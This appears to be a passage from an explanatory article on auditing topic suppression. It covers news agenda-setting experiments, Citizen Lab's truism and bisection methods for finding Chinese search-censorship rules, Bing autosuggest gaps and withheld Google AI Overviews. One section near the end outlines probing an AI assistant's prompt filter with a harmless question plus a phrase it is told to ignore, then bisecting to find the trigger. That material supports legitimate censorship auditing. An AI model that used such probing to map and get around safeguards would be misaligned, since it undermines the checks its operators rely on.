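In 35 such experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, the researchers found that Twitter posts in the broad policy area rose by 19.4% on the first day, and that the effect faded to about zero by the sixth. Over the week, the stories produced an average of 13,166 additional posts. The paper's main figure, an increase of 62.7%, is relative to an average single day. Relative to the whole week's discussion, the increase was 10.4%.

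Most of this increase came from more people posting, not from a few enthusiasts posting more often. On the first day, 3,287 more people than usual posted about the policy area, an increase of 23.9%. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions.

The experiments covered only stories that could wait for a randomly chosen date, which ruled out breaking news, and mostly took place in quiet weeks, so the results may not apply to a major event. The experiments also measured what people wrote on Twitter, which is not the same as what the wider public thought important. Like the New Haven experiments, they added coverage. If a feed hid stories from three small outlets, discussion might fall by a similar amount, but King and colleagues didn't test that.

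Auditors could adapt the design by having cooperating publishers release stories on a topic they suspect is being suppressed and on a control topic, each in randomly chosen weeks. They would then record how many people the platform showed each story to. Random timing would stop outside events from systematically favouring one topic.

A more recent experiment helps separate the effect of topic choice from that of a story's content. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news portal, and randomly varied whether participants saw true or false news about crime, the economy, the environment or gender equity. Accuracy had a large effect on factual knowledge, but almost none on political attitudes or policy preferences in the short term. An audit that measures only changes in attitudes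 could therefore miss much of the harm done by leaving out facts.

### How a rank correlation can hide a missing issue

Agenda-setting researchers often summarise their results with a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same issues. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of issues, d is the difference between an issue's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

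Suppose an auditor compares each of two feeds with the same reference. In this invented example, each percentage is one issue's share of the posts about the five issues.

| Issue | Reference | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 30% (1st) | 35% (1st) | 27% (2nd) |
| Health | 25% (2nd) | 29% (2nd) | 28% (1st) |
| Crime | 20% (3rd) | 24% (3rd) | 17% (4th) |
| Protest | 15% (4th) | 0% (5th) | 18% (3rd) |
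| Climate | 10% (5th) | 12% (4th) | 10% (5th) |

Feed A has removed the protest completely, but only two issues have moved, by one place each. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Feed B gives the protest slightly more space than the reference does. Four of its issues have moved by one place, so the sum is 4 and ρ is 0.8, which is lower than the score of the feed that removed the protest. If the protest had been fifth in the reference, removing it would have changed no ranks and ρ would have been 1.

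Correlating the percentages themselves helps somewhat, because it reflects how far each share has moved. Feed A then scores 0.85 and Feed B 0.93. But 0.85 would still look like strong agreement in most agenda-setting studies, and the correlation would drop less for an issue that started with a small share.

Winter, Eyal and Rogers, in *Issue-Specific Agenda-Setting*, found that combining issues can also hide a relationship between coverage and concern. They compared front-page stories in the *Toronto Star* with four Canadian Gallup polls from 1977 and 1978. For inflation, unemployment and national unity individually, public concern correlated significantly with the amount of coverage in at least one of the six preceding months. When they added the three issues together, they found no significant correlation in any month. Four polls are very little data, and they used a lenient 10% threshold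 for significance. Six of the 18 single-issue correlations passed that threshold, compared with about two expected by chance.

An audit therefore needs a separate exposure gap for each issue. Where the counts allow, the auditor can calculate it with the formula from the first section. In Feed A, four issues have about 1.2 times their reference share because they fill the space left by the protest. The protest has a count of zero, so the auditor can give only an upper limit on its share.

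Measuring the gap for each issue separately can still miss suppression if the issues are defined too broadly. If an auditor counts a protest under "foreign affairs", for example, extra stories about trade talks could offset the missing posts about the protest. Narrower categories avoid this, but they contain fewer posts, so the estimates are less certain.

### Choosing a reference

The example assumed that the auditor already had a reference. In practice, the auditor has to decide whose idea of importance to use, and four common choices favour different kinds of topic.

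Measuring public attention by news volume means accepting editors' judgement of what deserves attention. Archives make stories easy to count, but convenience can also determine which outlets researchers include. *The news media and the agenda for noncommunicable diseases*, a study of Malawi, used headlines from two online outlets because the researchers could collect them systematically. It notes that it did not capture other print and online news, broadcasting or social media. Adding more outlets may not add much independent evidence, since smaller newspapers often follow the larger ones. The press can also neglect a subject consistently. *News media coverage of the U.S. social safety net* cites research showing that US news media pay more attention to diseases that disproportionately affect white people than to those that disproportionately affect Black people. An audit that used news volume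 as its baseline would not detect this imbalance in a feed that matched the news.

Using public concern as the reference lets ordinary people decide which issues matter, but the 1994 polls on crime show how much their answers can depend on the news. Answers also depend on the wording of the question. Asking about the most important problem facing "this country" is a poor way to measure how much people care about a protest abroad. The choice of people to survey matters too. *Who Leads?* found a correlation of 0.55 between the issues that US media outlets and the general public paid attention to, but 0.79 between the media and supporters of either main party. The same coverage therefore looks much more representative when it is compared with the issues that politically engaged people follow.

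Public concern depends least on the media when people experience a problem themselves. Winter and colleagues cite research by Zucker, who found agenda-setting effects for pollution, drug abuse and energy but not for the cost of living, unemployment or crime. Shoppers notice rising prices whatever their feed shows them, but they have no such direct way to learn of a protest in another country. Polls are therefore least useful as a reference for the topics a government could most easily hide.

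Search demand, the number of people looking for a subject, measures importance by curiosity. It records what people do rather than what they tell a pollster, and an auditor can track it daily. But searches, like clicks, partly depend on what people have already seen, so demand may fall along with exposure and hide the gap between them. Search data from before exposure changed are safer, provided the topic would otherwise have stayed in the news.

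Experts can identify an important subject that neither the press nor the public has noticed. But they need a standard for importance, and the ranking depends on which one they choose. Heart disease ranks above unemployment if they count deaths, but may rank below it if they count lost income. Specialists may also overrate their own field, so the choice of panel can decide the result regardless of what the feed contains.

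Timing complicates all four. In the Canadian data, concern about inflation best matched coverage from the month before the poll, while concern about unemployment best matched coverage from five months before it. An auditor who compared this week's feed with this week's poll might mistake an ordinary delay for suppression.

A control topic can cancel a bias that affects similar topics alike, such as newspapers' neglect of foreign protests, but not a bias against one country. The auditor should choose the reference, the control topics and the time lag before looking at the feed, because someone who chooses them afterwards can make almost any topic look neglected.

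## Chinese search engines that show only approved sources

Auditors can test search engines with queries that always return results unless a filter interferes. This test is more exact than comparisons with news coverage, polls or search demand, which give only rough estimates of how much exposure a topic should get. In a 2023 study, Citizen Lab ran such queries on eight platforms in China. Three were web search engines: Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft Bing. The others were Weibo, the video sites Bilibili and Douyin, the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao and the online shop Jingdong. The researchers found more than 60,000 rules for hiding some or all of a search's results.

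The companies run these filters themselves, an arrangement that ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* describes as outsourcing by the state. Each company draws up its own list of sensitive words, and those that remove too little risk fines or the loss of their licences. A search engine can hide a site from people searching for one subject and show it to everyone else. The Great Firewall, by contrast, usually has to block a whole site or leave it open, because most websites encrypt their traffic, and a blocked site produces a visible connection error.

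### Why a missing result is ambiguous

Citizen Lab distinguishes transparent censorship, in which the server sends a distinctive signal when a query contains sensitive content, from opaque censorship, in which it leaves out matching results without any signal. When censorship is opaque, an auditor cannot tell whether the platform hid the pages or they never existed. Similarly, if every result about a minor official comes from state media, the platform may be excluding other sources, or nobody else may have written about that person.

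Whether a site counts as transparent depends on what an auditor can detect, which may be more than a user sees. Bilibili counts as transparent because its server returns a special error code, though people using the site normally don't see the code.

Early studies had no good way to tell whether a missing page had been censored or was never in the search engine's index. In 2006, Reporters Without Borders tested six terms by hand and compared the first ten results on each search engine. That approach assumes that the engine showing the most politically sensitive pages censors the least, although another engine may have fewer such pages in its index. *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* (2011) automated the work and tested tens of thousands of popular search terms. It also warned that search engines could easily hide many of the features its tests relied on.

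### Queries that must return results

Citizen Lab's solution was the truism, a query that should return results whatever string of text the auditor puts into it. On Bing, the truism is "microsoft | string", where the vertical bar means "or". Many pages contain the word "microsoft", so the query should return results even if no page contains the string. If it returns nothing, the string must have triggered the filter.

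The truism for Baidu, "site:com.cn -(string)", uses a minus sign to request pages with addresses ending in com.cn that do not contain the string. A huge number of pages match. But Baidu's filter scans the query for sensitive words without accounting for the minus sign, so a request to exclude a banned phrase still triggers it. This method failed on Bing, whose filter ignores excluded words, so the researchers had to find a suitable truism for each platform.

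Searching for pages that either contain or do not contain Xi Jinping's name turned out to be less useful. Every page on the web should match this query, but search engines sometimes reported fewer results for it than for the name alone.

These queries detect hard censorship. To detect soft censorship, the researchers limited the search to microsoft.com, which was unlikely to be on any approved list. They chose it because it is popular, foreign-run and accessible in China. The Baidu query became "site:microsoft.com -(string)", and the Bing query became "site:microsoft.com (microsoft | string)". If the filter allows only approved sources, it removes every page on microsoft.com and the search returns no results.

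| Bing query | No censorship | Soft censorship | Hard censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string alone | Any sites, or nothing | Approved sites, or nothing | Nothing |
| "microsoft" or the string | Any sites | Approved sites | Nothing |
| The same, on microsoft.com only | Results | Nothing | Nothing |

An auditor needs both of the last two queries, because the microsoft.com search is empty under either kind of censorship. The same idea works on Weibo, where soft censorship shows only posts from verified accounts. The researchers searched there for a pair of symbols that only unverified accounts had posted.

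### Finding the words that trigger a rule

In 2022, Xi Jinping and the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau had a heated conversation in public. The journalist Wenhao Ma then reported that Weibo was censoring searches for "Trudeau", for "little potato", a Chinese nickname for him, and for the English word "potato". Weibo was restricting "potato", but only because the word contains "pot", slang for marijuana. An auditor who didn't find the exact trigger would have counted this drug rule as political censorship.

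Citizen Lab finds triggers by bisection, repeatedly cutting the text and checking whether what remains still sets off the filter. For example, an auditor could start with the 16-letter string "bakedpotatosalad" and put each shortened version into the Weibo truism.

1. The first eight letters, "bakedpot", are still restricted, so the second half is unnecessary.
2. The first four letters, "bake", are not restricted, so the trigger ends somewhere from the fifth to the eighth letter.
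3. Neither "bakedp" nor "bakedpo" is restricted, so the trigger ends with the eighth letter, "t".
4. The auditor now cuts "bakedpot" from the front. The filter restricts "dpot" but not "ot", and it restricts "pot". The trigger is therefore "pot".

This takes seven queries. The text contains 136 possible runs of letters, so testing them all would take far longer.

Some rules apply only when several keywords appear together. For a rule such as "Xi + Jinping + gif", the program finds "gif" first. Because "gif" has no effect alone, the program then searches the preceding text for the other two keywords. Platforms sometimes give inconsistent results, so the researchers repeated the process twice more over about three hours before accepting a rule. Citizen Lab stresses that the result is an exact trigger, not a statistical estimate.

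An unexplained restriction can also have a political motive. One example is the Hong Kong entertainer Alvin Ng, who has no obvious connection with dissent. His Chinese name contains the character for "bridge", which became sensitive after a protest on Beijing's Sitong Bridge.

### Names, old blocklists and daily news

The study's three experiments used different sources of text. In the first, in October 2022, the researchers tested the list of 18,863 notable names on every platform, not only on Bing. They had chosen the names by popularity so that their own expectations would not determine the results. Of these names, 1,054 were censored on at least one platform, including 449 that faced only soft censorship. Weibo restricted the most names, 474. Among the search engines, Sogou restricted 282, Baidu 219 and Bing 189.

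Baidu and Sogou each hid all results for the same two people and no one else: Xi Mingze, who is Xi Jinping's daughter, and Xu Xiaodong, a martial artist critical of the authorities. Citizen Lab doubted that this was a coincidence, because Xu is much less prominent than many politicians whose names were censored less strictly. The companies may have used a common list or received the same instruction.

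The second experiment, in February 2023, drew on 505,903 keywords from blocklists researchers had previously found in other Chinese products. Companies often reuse old lists, so this was an efficient way to find rules, and it found 60,774. But the method favours the kinds of rule researchers already know about. Douyin is missing from the results because it detected and blocked the automated testing.

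The third experiment can find rules on new subjects. Starting on 1 January 2023, a program checked 16 news feeds every minute and tested the text of new articles on seven of the platforms. The feeds were in Mandarin, Cantonese, Tibetan and Uyghur, and ranged from the Communist Party's *People's Daily* to outlets highly critical of Beijing. By 2 April, the program had found new rules on all seven platforms, from 115 on Bing to 4,438 on Sogou.

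A newly discovered rule may be years old, but some must be recent because they concern recent events. Weibo restricted searches for "Chinese spy balloon" after the United States shot one down in February. Baidu blocked searches that combined "arrest warrant", "Putin" and "Xi Jinping" after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for the Russian president in March, days before Xi visited him. This method works only for subjects that at least one of the feeds covers.

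### Fewer rules, broader effects

Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character for Xi's surname, many of them for puns or insults. Bing had only one, but it restricted more searches because it applied to any query containing the character. The number of rules is therefore a misleading measure of how strict each search engine was about Xi.

Citizen Lab measured the breadth of each rule by using the Canadian version of Bing to count the web pages that contained all of the rule's keywords. By this measure, Baidu censored slightly more than Bing overall, mostly because of its rules on sex, illicit goods and other crime, while Bing censored more political and religious material. Sogou was the strictest of the three search engines, and Weibo had the highest score of any platform. Fox News therefore overstated Bing's censorship when it reported that Bing restricted results more than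 any of the other platforms.

The measure has an important weakness because it counts web pages instead of user searches. The character for Xi's surname also appears in everyday Chinese words such as "study" and "habit", so pages unrelated to politics could account for much of Bing's political score.

The researchers also tested which sites could still appear under soft censorship, using 83 names that all three search engines restricted and 326 sites that had appeared in the results. Bing allowed the same 92 sites for every name. Baidu mostly used two lists, one of 70 sites and one of 301, and Sogou's lists ranged from 13 to 67 sites. Most sites on every list were state-approved news outlets, so a longer list does not necessarily offer more varied views.

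When a query contained two restricted names with different lists of approved sources, swapping the names did not change which list applied. This suggests that the software checks its rules in a fixed order and stops at the first match. An auditor could use this to work out part of the order, which may help to date new rules or show that two companies copied the same blocklist.

Microsoft told Fox News that it had not yet been able to analyse the findings fully and was contacting Citizen Lab. It has also told The Register that Bing is "the least censored search engine in China" and removes results only in response to narrow legal orders, but a rule covering every query that contains a common character is hard to describe as narrow. Bing may well give users in China access to foreign pages that its rivals lack, but Citizen Lab did not measure this.

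The comparison describes Bing in 2022 and 2023, and Citizen Lab's *Bing* page lists no newer study of the search engine. The title of Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Blacklist of Political Subjects on Bing in China Grows* (2024) suggests later changes.

### What the tests can miss

Citizen Lab assumed that each rule is a sequence of keywords that triggers censorship wherever it appears in a query. This assumption fit most platforms well but did not always hold for Bing and Jingdong. Bing restricted "89 Tiananmen" and "1989 Tiananmen" in Chinese, but not "989 Tiananmen", even though the last query also contains "89 Tiananmen". The characters next to a keyword evidently affect censorship in some cases, so the study may have undercounted the rules on these two platforms.

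Bing's hard censorship did not fit the model at all. Bisection produced four supposed rules, all sexual and mostly nonsensical, including one that repeated the word "you" three times before an obscenity. The researchers suspect they had triggered a machine-learning filter trained to recognise pornographic searches. Such a filter scores the query as a whole, so cutting the query down leaves whatever fragment still scores above the threshold.

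The method also misses rules that apply only when a query exactly matches a phrase, and it cannot count posts that a platform deleted or that people were afraid to write. It doesn't detect low ranking either, because a truism would still succeed if Baidu moved critical pages to the tenth page of results.

Blacklists of particular sites would also escape detection unless they included microsoft.com. In 2014 the monitoring group GreatFire reported that Bing never showed 329 websites to users in China, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New research claims that Microsoft's Bing censors heavily within China*. To find such a blacklist, an auditor would have to test sites one by one.

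### Missing suggestions in North America

A search engine can discourage a search before the user has finished typing it. In *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), Knockel and Ruan of Citizen Lab examined the suggestions that Bing shows below the search box. In December 2021, they tested 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters, using settings for China, the United States and Canada. They typed each name without its last letter, then in full, then with a space after it. They counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it even though it had at least 35 recorded searches in that region over six months. They set this minimum because search engines rarely suggest unpopular queries.

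With Bing set to English and the United States, 32 names in Chinese characters met this definition. Of these, 30 belonged to people who are politically sensitive in China, such as party leaders and dissidents. Of 120 randomly chosen names that Bing did suggest, 11 were politically sensitive.

Knockel and Ruan used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely such a gap would be by chance. The two groups contain 152 names, of which 41 are politically sensitive. If sensitivity made no difference, the 32 missing names would be like a random draw from the 152, and about nine of them would be sensitive. The probability of drawing exactly k sensitive names is

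P(k) = C(41, k) × C(111, 32 − k) / C(152, 32)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Adding the probabilities for 30, 31 and 32 gives about 2.6 × 10^−20, so chance is not a credible explanation. Vice reported the result the wrong way round, as if Bing had censored 93.8% of the sensitive names. The figure actually means that 93.8% of the censored names were sensitive.

The evidence for names in English letters was initially weak. Most of the missing names belonged to people associated with pornography, and others contained "Dick", as in Dick Cheney. Only 11 of 641 were politically sensitive in China, against one of 120 in the comparison group, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). Because Bing might also have been bad at suggesting Chinese names in general, the researchers then compared only names in pinyin, the standard way of writing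 Chinese in Latin letters. All eight missing names were sensitive, compared with 18 of the 120 that Bing suggested (p ≈ 10^−6). Running a second test after an inconclusive first one makes a false positive more likely, but a result this strong would remain significant after correcting for many tests.

The threshold of 35 searches is a weaker part of the design. Knockel and Ruan chose it because names above it tended to fall into recognisable categories, including Chinese politics, so their count of censored names partly reflects what they expected censorship to look like. Requiring the same search volume in the comparison group reduces the problem.

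A simpler test uses dates, which avoids judging whose name is sensitive. On 18 May 2022, the researchers typed all 366 dates into Bing, so that every other date served as a control for 4 June, the anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown. In the American version, "june fourth" was the only date for which Bing suggested none of the three forms. In the Canadian version, Bing failed to suggest one form of "june fourth", but it also failed to suggest one form of "july twenty fourth", which has no known political significance, so isolated failures do happen by accident.

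Microsoft told Vice that it had fixed a misconfiguration affecting a small number of users and could not reproduce some of the other examples. It also said that a missing suggestion does not mean Bing has blocked it. That is true of any single name, but it does not explain why the missing names were disproportionately political. The date test took place after Microsoft replied to the researchers, so the fix had not removed the whole problem.

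None of this shows that Microsoft meant to censor Americans. Bing's suggestions in the United States closely resembled those in its China versions, which suggests that they share data or software. Censored searches in China could have influenced suggestions elsewhere, but this would not explain why Xi Jinping's name was missing, since people in China can search for him freely. Knockel and Ruan also note that the missing names changed over time, as might happen if the censorship were an accidental result of a complicated system.

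Search suggestions can also affect what people search for. In China, Bing's suggestions for "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, included phrases such as "Falun Gong dangers". When the government made Bing suspend suggestions for several weeks from December 2021, recorded searches for those phrases disappeared. An auditor who used search volume as a reference would have mistaken the effect of Bing's suggestions for public interest.

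### From keywords to AI search

Later Citizen Lab research found the same kind of filter in translation software. In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) tested services from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft, and found more than 10,000 rules that removed a line, a sentence or the entire translation. Only Alibaba told users about the removals. Auditors can look for such omissions by comparing the translation with the original, since every sentence should have a counterpart. Microsoft's Bing was again stricter than some Chinese rivals. According to The Daily Cyber & Tech Digest, it blocked the whole translation if the text mentioned Xi.

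An AI assistant may have a similar keyword filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. An auditor could test for one by asking for the sum of two and two and adding a sensitive phrase that the assistant is told to ignore. If the assistant returns an error with that phrase but never with harmless ones, the auditor can probably find the trigger by bisecting the phrase.

Suppression that a model learned in training is harder to isolate. Citizen Lab mentions that the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked ChatGPT what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would be. The question contains the answer, but ChatGPT replied that nobody could predict it. Something clearly interfered. It could have been a separate filter or the model's learned caution about religion and politics, and there may be no particular word that triggered it.

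Randomness also makes the search harder. If each of the seven steps in the "potato" example gave the right answer 95% of the time, the search would succeed only about 70% of the time. Repeating each step five times and taking the majority result would raise this to about 99%, if errors were independent. But repetition cannot help if the system responds to the meaning of the whole text, because every cut changes the meaning. Youdao's translator may work partly this way. Lantern, which makes software for bypassing censorship, says in its summary of the translation study that some of Youdao's apparent rules were strings of repeated characters that no person would have written.

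The test for soft censorship can also fail on AI search. A system that rewrites a question before searching may drop an instruction to use only microsoft.com, and it can produce a fluent answer even when it finds no pages. Auditors can instead ask about sensitive and control topics many times and compare the share of cited sources that are on a known approved list. This gives an estimate with a margin of error, and it measures only the choice of sources. An AI summary like Baidu's or Google's could cite an independent newspaper but omit its main finding.

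*The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (Ahmed and Knockel, 2024) raises the possibility that a model's views could come from censored training text. A search for trigger words would also find nothing in such a model, because no filter is involved.

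## Google's AI Overviews and the queries that get no AI answer

Google often shows an AI Overview, a short summary that a language model writes from web pages, above its ordinary links. It can withhold the summary without removing any links, whereas the Chinese search engines restrict the links themselves. A missing overview could be a mild form of suppression, but usually it is missing because Google doesn't try to summarise every search.

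### How Google decides

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains that a customised Gemini model works with the company's ranking systems to find and summarise relevant pages. Google wants overviews to appear only when they add something to the ordinary results and its systems have high confidence in the answer. It also aims to keep them off "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics", and says they may not appear for breaking news or where the web has little reliable material. The document doesn't list the sensitive topics.

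Robby Stein, a Google vice-president, told CNN that the company also tries overviews on a type of query and drops them if people don't engage with them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement*. A topic could therefore lose its overviews because of a sensitivity rule, poor sources, recent news or low engagement, and the results page could look the same in each case.

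### Overviews on trending searches

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Each day they took queries from 19 Google Trends categories and entered each one in a fresh browser profile, using servers in Northern Virginia. The results therefore describe what Google shows to users with no browsing history in one part of the United States. Google returned an overview for 7,583 queries, or 13.7%.

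| Category | Queries | With an overview | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 546 | 46.1% |
| Science | 1,560 | 622 | 39.9% |
| Health | 278 | 74 | 26.6% |
| Business and finance | 3,360 | 880 | 26.2% |
| Entertainment | 8,251 | 1,348 | 16.3% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 2,782 | 9.8% |
| Law and government | 2,924 | 280 | 9.6% |
| Travel and transport | 265 | 23 | 8.7% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 162 | 7.5% |
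| Climate | 1,735 | 128 | 7.4% |
| Beauty and fashion | 142 | 5 | 3.5% |

The other eight categories had rates between 10.3% and 24.6%. Xu and colleagues interpret the low rates for politically sensitive categories as a sign of undisclosed editorial discretion. But several categories that nobody has an obvious motive to suppress had similar rates. Climate, where weather forecasts were a common subject, was level with politics, and sports was level with law and government. Health is also sensitive, yet its rate was almost twice the average.

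### Topic or type of query

The way people phrase their searches could explain much of the variation. Questions triggered an overview 64.7% of the time and other queries 9.5%. If a share q of a category's queries are questions, and topic makes no difference, its expected rate is

64.7% × q + 9.5% × (1 − q)

A category in which 30% of queries are questions would have a rate of about 26%, and one with no questions would have a rate of 9.5%. Two categories could therefore differ by more than 16 percentage points without any topic policy.

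Politics queries got an overview 7.5% of the time (162 of 2,166), below even the 9.5% expected of a category without questions, which would have produced about 206. But query length also matters. Among queries that were not questions, 3.4% of two-word queries got an overview, compared with 12.6% of three-word queries. A category with 55% two-word and 45% three-word queries of this kind would have about the same rate as politics. Many trending political searches may be just a politician's first and last name.

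Xu and colleagues report rates by topic, by question word and by length, but they don't compare topics within each type of query, so we can't tell from their figures whether there is a rule against political overviews. The researchers have released their data, so others could compare, for example, two-word political searches with two-word sports searches.

A fair comparison would match what people want to know as well as how they word it. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) had Gemini rewrite 1,000 real questions as keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". The questions got an overview 86.2% of the time and the keyword versions 76.5%. This gap of about 10 points is much smaller than the 55-point gap in the trending data, which suggests that people who type questions mostly want different things from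 people who type keywords.

### Political questions that get answers

Grossman and colleagues also asked Google what each current member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Google returned an overview for 93.8% of these questions, compared with 8.1% of the trending queries in the same study. It also often returned overviews for debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, and a third of those overviews opened by answering yes or no. These results are hard to reconcile with a blanket rule against overviews on politics. Google could still have a narrower rule, since asking what a politician is known for is among the most harmless political questions.

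Recency may also help explain the low rate in politics. Grossman and colleagues found overviews for 4.8% of queries that had begun trending within the past five days and 12.7% of older ones, which fits Google's stated caution about breaking news. But the pattern isn't consistent, since the rate in Xu and colleagues' data rose to 32.1% on the day NASA launched Artemis II.

The best evidence of a topic rule comes from repeating identical searches. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so changes in wording can't explain differences between the years. About 1% of Covid queries got an AI answer in 2024, compared with 66% in 2025. Other health queries are a useful control. In the seven countries that already had overviews in 2024, 51% of health queries got one that year, and the rate rose by only 42% in relative terms by 2025. The general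 expansion of overviews can't explain the much larger increase for Covid, so Google was very probably holding back overviews on Covid in 2024.

Aral and colleagues link the change to President Donald Trump's January 2025 executive order condemning the previous administration's efforts against misinformation, and say that it happened "almost overnight". Two sets of searches a year apart cannot date the change that precisely. Another possible explanation is that Google became more confident in its answers about Covid as the subject became less urgent.

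### Answers that Google wrote and then hid

Page code sometimes contains direct evidence that Google withheld an AI answer. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues submitted 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care to Google in April 2025. Google displayed an overview for 1,272 of them. For 157 of the remaining 236, or about two-thirds, the code contained a complete overview that the page did not display.

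The hidden answers often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content, which might suggest political filtering, but they were also worse than the visible ones. About 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible answers, and they more often contradicted the website text Google quoted on the same page. A quality filter could have hidden them without any rule about abortion or vaccines. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor would need to check whether Google also hid relevant, accurate answers on those subjects.

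Xu and colleagues found seven pages whose code contained a hidden message that no overview was available, and excluded them from the analysis. An audit of suppression should keep such pages and examine them separately.

Even a policy that Google announces may only moderately affect how often overviews appear. For *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), researchers searched Google for the titles of 1,000 Reddit posts. Overviews appeared for 57% of the ordinary titles and 38% of those from explicit forums, although Google says it keeps explicit material out of them. Without the accompanying pictures, many of the explicit posts' titles looked like harmless searches. Google answered these from other pages and never cited an explicit Reddit post, so the policy affected which sources Google used more than how often overviews appeared.

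### Trump, Biden and paired queries

A sharper test is to submit two queries that differ only in the name or topic suspected of being suppressed. In autumn 2025 several news outlets did this with questions about the mental health of Trump and his predecessor, Joe Biden. The Verge published the original report, and others repeated the test with varying results. In the table, The Verge's results come from Madhyamam Online's *Google restricts AI responses linking Trump to dementia, says report*, and Newsweek's come from AlterNet's *'Gross signs of dementia'*. The other results come from Lubin's *Google AI Overview appears to block results on searches*, written for The Independent, and from the technology site MobileSyrup.

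| Test | Subject of the query | Trump | Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge | Signs of dementia | No overview | No overview |
| The Independent | Cognitive decline | No overview | Overview |
| Newsweek | Signs of dementia | No overview | Overview |
| MobileSyrup | Mental acuity | No overview | No overview |

The Verge and The Independent also tried AI Mode, a separate tab that normally gives a longer AI answer. Both got a list of links for Trump and a written answer for Biden.

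The reports show that Google sometimes treated the two names differently, but they are weak evidence of a rule protecting Trump. In total, two of the four searches about Biden produced an overview, and none of the four about Trump did. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 43% of the time. MobileSyrup got no overview for any question about either president, which suggests a broader restriction, at least where its reporter was searching.

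Google denied any bias. A spokesperson told Lubin that its systems automatically determine when an AI response will be useful and that "it's not always 100 percent consistent". That is true, but the inconsistency is usually small. When Xu and colleagues compared repeats of the same query on different days, the results matched on whether an overview appeared in 96% of cases. The spokesperson also said that AI Mode may show only links for current events. This could explain the difference, since Trump was in office and Biden was not.

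*Google appears to be throttling AI searches about Trump's obviously addled mental state* (Kennedy, 2025) quotes The Verge's suggestion that Google might be worried about accuracy or about the president's reaction. That week, Google agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit Trump brought after YouTube suspended him. The settlement gave Google a plausible reason to avoid offending him, but the timing doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

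A proper test would use many questions. An auditor might write 50 questions about age and health and submit each one twice at the same time, once with each name. If only one name gets an overview for 16 of the questions, and the missing overview is Trump's in 14 of those, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only 0.4% of the time. The auditor could also include other serving leaders to check whether being in office explains the gap, and harmless questions, such as where each man was born, to check whether Google restricts the name itself or only its combination with dementia.

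The wording must otherwise be identical, because a single word can affect whether an overview appears. Hu and colleagues got an overview for 76% of questions asking whether something was "safe" for a baby or a pregnant woman, and for 87% of those asking whether it was "unsafe".

### Disclosure and harm

In some of the Trump searches, Google displayed the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search". Users could see that an overview was missing, but not why. According to The Daily Beast, the message later disappeared while the overview was still missing, so users no longer had any sign that Google had withheld something.

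Google's published statement about sensitive topics makes the general practice less covert, but someone who gets no overview still can't tell whether the policy was responsible, because 86% of trending searches don't get one. They could tell if Google published a list of restricted topics or showed a notice whenever a restriction applied.

Losing the summary may do little harm when the links remain, and it can even help the original sources. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis in which US users clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits without a summary and 8% of visits with one. Those figures show only a correlation, but Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which overviews reduced such clicks by 38%. However, in the other 85% of Pew's visits without a summary, users clicked no ordinary result. Most of them probably saw only headlines and short extracts, so a missing summary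 makes it somewhat harder for casual readers to get an answer.

Withholding a summary for only one side is more worrying than a missing summary on its own. When Newsweek asked about Biden, the overview described public concern about his cognitive abilities. Someone who ran both searches without opening a link would have read a summary of concerns about Biden but not about Trump.

### Sources an overview adds or leaves out

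When an overview does appear, its choice of sources affects which accounts of a subject people see. Google says top web results support its overviews, but Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that the system uses "query fan-out", running several related searches in the background, so it can cite pages the user's own search did not bring up.

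These extra sources averaged 0.757 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.724 for cited sources that were also on the first page. The 29.8% figure counts sources that the overview added, so it doesn't measure suppression. An auditor looking for suppression would check which first-page sources the overview left out, and whether it left out sources more often for sensitive topics than for control topics.

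That check needs many repeats, because a newspaper's absence from one overview is very weak evidence of suppression. When Xu and colleagues got overviews for the same query on two different days, both overviews cited exactly the same set of pages only 0.24% of the time.

The study also uses the word "omission" in a way that could mislead someone looking for suppressed topics. Xu and colleagues broke the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and labelled 7% of them "omitted", meaning that the overview made the claim but the cited pages did not mention it. For example, one overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. To measure what an overview leaves out, a researcher would have to start with the facts in the sources and check whether the overview mentions them.

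Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 93.7% of the claims in political overviews, but their test cannot detect facts that the overviews left out.

### Baidu and Google

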